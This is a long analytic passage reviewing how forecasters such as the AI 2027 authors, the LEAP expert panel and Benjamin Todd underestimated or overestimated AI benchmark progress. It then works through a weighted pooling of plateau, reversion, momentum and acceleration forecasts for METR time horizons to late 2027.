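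Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, though the figure depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while pooling the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the lower figures were the better guide.

Some quantities were well behind the scenario's predictions. It had SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

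The grade then rose. A preliminary update put the pace at about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August. The scenario's revenue forecast for September was far too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

In autumn 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version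 of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The estimate is uncertain and covers one company, but it suggests that forecasters who expect fast progress can also underestimate it.

### Forecasts that progress overtook in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a continuing series of such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute began the surveys in June 2025 with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, together with superforecasters and members of the public. On questions where forecasters could give ranges, disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the total variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for 49%. The variance of a linear pool is the sum of these two parts, so disagreement makes the pooled distribution about 1.4 times as wide as a typical forecaster's.

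The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Todd reports that the score reached 94% by September 2026, already above the 2030 forecasts of roughly three-quarters of the experts.

The best AI score on a programming test passed the median expert's forecast for 2026 within weeks. In the survey of 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

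The set contained only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so this result needs some caution. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time, and the question counts the best of many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The median forecast was almost certainly too low, but the percentages make the size of the error look more certain than it is.

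The panel also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

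The experts' median amounts to about 1.2 doublings over the rest of the year, or one every seven months. Others estimated a much faster pace. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. With a four-month doubling time, 1.5 hours would grow to about 6.4 hours by the end of December. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine.

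Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annual revenue by the end of 2026. Todd notes that the two companies were already at $100 billion by July.

Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. Such problems include the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000 as the most important in the field. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given only a 7% chance of this by December 2027, and calls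 his estimate "woefully off". The LEAP forecast is the easiest of the three to defend, since an event with a 60% chance of happening within 15 years can happen early.

### Benjamin Todd's halfway forecasts

Todd's review is especially useful because he explains how he arrived at his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in all areas) had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The article included figures for the end of 2026 under a "continuation of trend". Many people accused him of believing the AI companies' hype, but in his review he judged that about three of the figures were on track and three or four had predicted progress that was too slow.

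In August 2025 he joined LEAP and made formal forecasts. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 40% by the end of 2025. His forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, and the score passed it a year early. By his count, the results had fallen within his ranges for three of his formal forecasts, and in two he had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

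He says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecast halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. His forecasts were wrong because the faster trend continued. He adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration and underrated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise, because a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size on a log scale as one from 10% to 20%.

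A halfway forecast puts a weight of 0.5 on momentum, so it is too low by half of G if progress stays on the faster trend, and by more if progress speeds up further.

A weight of 0.5 was a reasonable starting point. Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs suggested a weight below 0.5, so 0.5 already gave momentum more weight than those data supported. It also adds only 0.25G² to the expected squared error whether the trend holds or reverts, while choosing the wrong trend adds G².

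But Todd's March 2025 article gave an argument for a higher p. It mainly claimed that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, further training with rewards, more computing time for models to think, and software that lets them act as agents. If those sources caused the faster trend, his argument implied a p close to 1, but his numbers implied about half that because he didn't use his view of the cause to set the weight.

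Splitting the difference also explains only part of his FrontierMath miss. On the log-odds scale, which suits a score that can't pass 100%, the best score rose during 2025 by 3.5 if measured from the 2% before o3, or by 0.8 if measured from the 24% after it. Another year at the same rate would have brought it to 96% or 60%, both well above his 32%. A momentum forecast therefore depends heavily on where the forecaster decides the recent trend begins.

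By the end of 2025 he had corrected for the trend and the log scale, and he says his forecasts improved. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon seemed on track in October 2026. He may have overcorrected on revenue, expecting leading AI companies to reach $225 billion by the end of the year. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, he moved towards the momentum rule after it had worked for a period, which is a warning sign in any panel.

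### How often the spread contained the outcome

In each LEAP question below, the median was too low or nearly overtaken, while a minority of forecasters were much closer.

| Question | Median expert | Faster forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 23% of experts said 90% or more | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) by 2030 | 33% | A quarter of superforecasters said 60% or more | 53% by the end of 2025 |
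| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Todd said 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Progress in 2025 was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted on most of its numbers and faster than LEAP's medians, so a pool that included both would have had forecasts on either side of many outcomes. The scenario and the AI Digest's median were both too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on revenue, so the pool would still have failed on those two measures.

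Bracketing of this kind is easy to achieve, though, because among 339 experts someone will almost always forecast above the outcome and someone below it. The weight that the faster forecasters would have needed matters more. For FrontierMath in 2030, Todd forecast 97% and the median expert 75%. An average of the two reaches the current score of 94% only with a weight of about 0.86 on Todd, and the score can still rise before 2030. No coordinator would have chosen that weight from a headcount, and few would have had good enough evidence about p to choose it any other way.

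A panel's forecasts can also include the right level but be years off on when it is reached, which matters to anyone planning for a particular date. The 94% score on FrontierMath is within the range experts forecast for 2030, but Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was already higher than most.

### How far these scores can be trusted

Some of the record exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. A tally of the LEAP forecasts today therefore overstates the share that were too low. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the AI Digest survey don't have this problem on questions whose target dates have passed, so they are better evidence.

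The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are also closely related. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 under the domain experts'. If a single underlying speed of progress decided all four, the chance could have been as high as that of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the evidence favours the experts by a factor of about 65 in the first case and less than 4 in the second. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because the same general improvements in AI raise many scores at once. In the AI Digest survey, o3 alone moved the starting point of three of the five benchmarks.

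All of these panels cover 2021 to 2026, when AI mostly beat expectations. As in the earlier example of three boom years, the whole record may amount to a single observation about whether trends continue. The tournament's hydrogen and carbon-capture questions show how the same forecasters do when a technology disappoints, but a panel trained only on AI scores would have no experience of that. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

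Todd is the only forecaster here who has said that he split the difference between two trends, and he said it after the results were in. We can only guess from the other forecasters' numbers what rule they used. An expert who forecast 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro may have expected the fast trend to fade, or may have thought that hard programming problems were a different kind of task. The panels have some of the evidence needed to find out, since Murphy and colleagues had 1.7 million words of LEAP members' written reasons to analyse. Nobody seems to have grouped those members by how persistent they assumed the trend would be and scored each group separately yet.

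## Pooling forecasts of AI capabilities step by step

Anyone forecasting AI capabilities for 2027 faces the same choice Todd did in early 2025, between a slower trend and a faster one. The choice is harder now because some people expect progress to speed up again and others expect it to stall. METR's time horizon is a good measure to practise on because it has years of published data and has been criticised in detail.

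Suppose a government office wants to forecast the 50% time horizon of the best public AI model in late November 2027. This is the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled person, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, which the model usually finishes much faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

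### Choosing the scale

Horizons grow by multiplying, so the coordinator should average forecasts of them in doublings.

Benchmark scores can't pass 100%, so log odds suit them better than doublings. Suppose a score rose from 50% to 80% last year, so that another 30 points would take it to 110%. In log odds, it rose from 0 to 1.39, and the same rise again gives a trend forecast of 2.77, or 94%. If the usual rise is half as large, the reversion forecast is 89%, and averaging the two forecasts in log odds with equal weights gives 92%. Faulty questions lower the real ceiling of some benchmarks. If the ceiling is 90%, the coordinator should calculate the odds from the distance to 90%, so a score of 80% has odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

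### How far to trust the measurements

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31, relying on estimates for the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Easy tasks can't make up for the shortage of long ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the tasks that take people up to four minutes and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that these successes give almost no information about the task length at which the model fails half the time. METR estimated that length at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

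Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for existing models. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question what a doubling of an AI's time horizon means. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

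Their finding could undermine the momentum rule. Horizons doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 320 minutes, and about three of those doublings fell in the easy stretch. But horizons also doubled 2.4 times in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5. That is one doubling every 113 days, all of it beyond the easy stretch. Two models with wide intervals aren't enough to be conclusive, but the fast pace doesn't seem to be due only to the scale.

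The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their level. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. So the coordinator should pool forecasts of growth and convert the result into hours only at the end.

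Even an accurate horizon may not be what the office needs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own research work. At 80% success, his extrapolation for 1 September gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own tasks. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since real research is messier than a self-contained problem with a checkable answer. Naam's evidence is a reason to ask the panel a separate question about real work, because averaging OpenAI's figure into a forecast of METR's chart would mix two measures.

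### The two baselines

METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Dividing 365 by each gives the doublings per year, and raising 2 to that power gives the yearly growth factor.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion rule | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6-fold |
| Equal weights | | 2.3 | 5.0-fold |
| Momentum rule | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9-fold |

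G is only about 0.9 doublings, partly because the average since 2019 already includes the fast years. A forecaster who considers the pre-2023 pace normal would predict less than 3.6-fold growth.

Enough time has passed to score these forecasts roughly. They started from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 and gave a best horizon a year later of 19 hours for reversion, 37 for momentum and 27 for equal weights. In November 2026 METR published a new version of its chart, to which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

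A working week is 40 hours, slightly above the momentum forecast. The new doubling time is about 110 days, or 3.3 doublings a year, which is tenfold growth and also above both baselines. To reach 3.3, the coordinator would have needed a weight of about 1.6 on momentum, which is impossible in an average of the two. The result is less decisive than it looks, though, because 110 days is within the 95% interval around the January estimate of 131 days (107 to 161), near its fast end, and the two levels come from different sets of tasks.

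The score also depends on what counts as recent. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which implies 17-fold growth in a year. A momentum forecaster who used that window would have predicted 93 hours, and equal weights on 93 and 19 would have given 42, close to the working week. The two forecasts would then have bracketed the outcome, which fell outside them with the other window. The coordinator should therefore fix the window before seeing the forecasts, and check how much the answer changes with a different one.

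For the year to November 2027, the momentum forecast should use the newest rate, 3.3 doublings. The reversion forecast can stay at 1.9 doublings because nobody has yet published a long-run rate for the new tasks. G is then 3.3 − 1.9 = 1.4.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as they fit continued growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Its inflection point, where growth in raw minutes starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, before the paper's publication in February 2026. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

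That comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. They say that the two are not directly comparable. Using errors in minutes also makes the fit depend mostly on the last few models, because earlier horizons were only a few minutes long.

Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the fitted inflection date of around June 2025. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and models released around then had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. The newest model in the paper's data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes. Opus 4.5, released within days of it, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, a result METR published seven weeks before the paper appeared. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours.

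Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the underlying language model's ability by its skill in step-by-step reasoning, which companies began to train in 2024, and gives each its own S-curve. The model puts the inflection point for the underlying ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. METR still found exponential growth five months after that date, although a trend fitted over several years could hide a recent slowdown.

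The idea behind the model doesn't depend on either date. A product of several S-curves looks exponential for as long as new ones keep starting, so past growth may have relied on a supply of breakthroughs that could run out. Ge and colleagues don't offer this as a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. METR objects that the early half of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Any particular estimate is therefore unreliable, but a ceiling could still be near.

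To add the plateau camp to the pool, the coordinator needs a number for next year. If the horizon follows a sigmoid whose inflection point is now, its ceiling is twice its present value, so it can double at most once more. A sigmoid that grew at 3.3 doublings a year early on would gain about 0.9 doublings in the year after its inflection point.

### The case for acceleration

The opposite argument is that AI now speeds up AI research, so each year's progress makes the next year's faster. It rests heavily on one investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) notes that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR's assessors saw no bottleneck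 that would stop the pace from rising further.

Partly because of that estimate, Lifland and colleagues now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI. Several of their simpler extrapolations point to 2027 even without further acceleration. But they say METR's report influenced their forecasts more than anything else did, so the three publications together amount to about one piece of evidence.

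That evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This is one of the few places in the debate where some forecasters have evidence that others lack. An outsider can reasonably give the acceleration camp somewhat more weight because METR's assessors saw the evidence, but should not also extremize the pooled forecast.

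The public part of the data allows a milder reading. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models and finds that it fits quite well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models were introduced, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The steeper slope is still acceleration, but a jump from building a bigger model may not recur next year. If it doesn't, a forecaster who counts it as part of the slope will predict too much growth.

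The speed-up may also be narrower than the headline figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and models are therefore easy to train by rewarding correct ones. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to work on is the bottleneck in research, faster coding will speed research up less than the coding scores suggest. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

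Time horizons don't yet show the acceleration. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the January estimate of just under three months for models since 2024. The change of tasks may explain this, and METR's chart covers public models, which may lag behind those companies use internally.

Growth could also speed up without self-improvement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that people can split a month-long project into parts much more easily than a one-hour task. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage far longer projects by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task. If it did, time horizons would rise abruptly and become much less meaningful as a measure, which is a problem for any forecast that puts the horizon at several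 working weeks.

To make a forecast, the acceleration camp has to assume how fast the pace will rise. If the pace doubles again over the coming year, rising evenly from 3.3 to about 6.7 doublings a year, the horizon doubles five times in that year.

### Weights and the pooled range

Suppose the coordinator uses these weights. The last column is the chance each camp gives to a horizon above 16 working weeks, which is four doublings from today's one week.

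| Camp | Doublings by November 2027 | Horizon | Weight | Chance of more than 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0.9 | 1.9 weeks | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Reversion | 1.9 | 3.7 weeks | 25% | 0.4% |
| Momentum | 3.3 | 9.8 weeks | 45% | 19% |
| Acceleration | 5.0 | 32 weeks | 20% | 89% |

Considering only momentum and reversion, these weights imply a persistence of 0.64. That is higher than the 0.24 to 0.45 that Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs supported, because the fast pace has lasted about three years and has a known cause, the training of models by reward on checkable tasks. It is well below 1 because companies can multiply their spending on that training only while it is a small share of their computing budget. The plateau camp gets 10% because its fitted dates have been poor forecasts but its argument about breakthroughs still stands. Acceleration gets 20% because its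 mechanism is plausible but the evidence for it comes mainly from one company and is mostly redacted. Another coordinator could defend giving acceleration 10% or 35%.

The weighted average is 3.05 doublings, or about 8.3 working weeks. A panel with only the momentum and reversion camps would reach the same average with a weight of 0.82 on momentum, so the extra camps mainly affect the range.

Calculating a range for the pooled forecast requires a standard deviation for each camp. METR's 95% intervals imply a standard deviation of about half a doubling for Opus 4.5 and 0.9 for Opus 4.6. Using 0.8 for every camp leaves some room for real surprises as well as measurement error. A linear pool suits forecasts of different futures. Its variance is 0.64 from the spread within camps plus 1.58 from the disagreement between them, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings and a 90% range of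 1.5 to 47 working weeks. Quantile averaging would give 3 to 21 weeks, which excludes the central forecasts of both the plateau and the acceleration camps. Unlike the earlier pool of two camps, this one has a single broad peak, because neighbouring camps are less than about two standard deviations apart.

With these weights, the chance of more than 16 weeks is 27%. Other weights give quite different answers.

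| Weights (plateau, reversion, momentum, acceleration) | Median | 90% range | Chance of more than 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 25%, 5% | 3.9 weeks | 1.1 to 24 weeks | 9% |
| 0%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 6.1 weeks | 1.8 to 20 weeks | 10% |
| 10%, 25%, 45%, 20% | 8.2 weeks | 1.5 to 47 weeks | 27% |
| 5%, 10%, 40%, 45% | 15 weeks | 2.2 to 63 weeks | 48% |

Moving ten points of weight from reversion to acceleration adds about nine percentage points to the chance of more than 16 weeks, while moving them from reversion to momentum adds only two. An office that cares about very long tasks should therefore question the panel most closely about the evidence for acceleration, since the choice between reversion and momentum hardly affects its answer. If it needs a figure in hours, the uncertainty about today's level also matters. A systematic error of the size ErnestScribbler describes would change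 the median from 8.2 weeks to 3.6 or 19.

### When to change the weights

New releases will test these forecasts long before November 2027. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the best public model improves at that interval, the camps expect these horizons:

| Camp | After one release (2.5 months) | After three releases (7.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1.2 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
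| Reversion | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Momentum | 1.6 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| Acceleration | 1.7 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

After one release, the forecasts are within half a week of each other, while the measurement could be off by a third or more in either direction. The coordinator updates the weights by multiplying each camp's weight by how likely the result was under that camp's forecast, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. If each horizon has a typical error of 0.54 doublings, as METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies, the error in the growth between two models is about 0.76 doublings. With that much error, a release that exactly matches the momentum forecast raises momentum's weight only from 45% to 46%.

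If the third release is also on the momentum forecast, at 4.2 weeks, the weights become roughly 3% for the plateau, 18% for reversion, 61% for momentum and 19% for acceleration. Even that result is only about twice as likely under momentum as under reversion. The evidence would be stronger if METR tested all the models on the same tasks, because a suite that happens to be too easy inflates every model's horizon, and much of that error cancels when the models are compared. If the error in growth were half as large, the result would be about 14 times as likely under momentum as under reversion. Changing the suite weakens the evidence, and the coordinator should then recalculate the whole trend before updating the weights.

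A horizon still under two weeks after three releases would favour the plateau camp, and one above six weeks would favour acceleration. A high figure alone would be weak evidence, since a single jump from a larger model could produce it. Growth that sped up over two successive gaps between releases would be better evidence, as would progress on the judgement tasks, where the models have so far failed, or a less redacted account of what METR saw at Anthropic. A report that reward-based training had come to take up most of a company's computing would favour reversion, even if the latest horizon were high.

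Forecasters have already overreacted to single models or been misled by them. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then, and GPT-5's was a little over two. His judgment was fair given the figures he had, but five months later METR's new task suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%.

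Cotra's experience was the opposite. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. She put her median slightly above the long-run trend because recent growth might be faster. When Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, she dropped that forecast and guessed more than 100. She had better evidence than the 12-hour figure, because the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. But if Faisal's report of a working week is right, the best measured horizon in November was about 40 hours, which is much closer to her first forecast than to her second.
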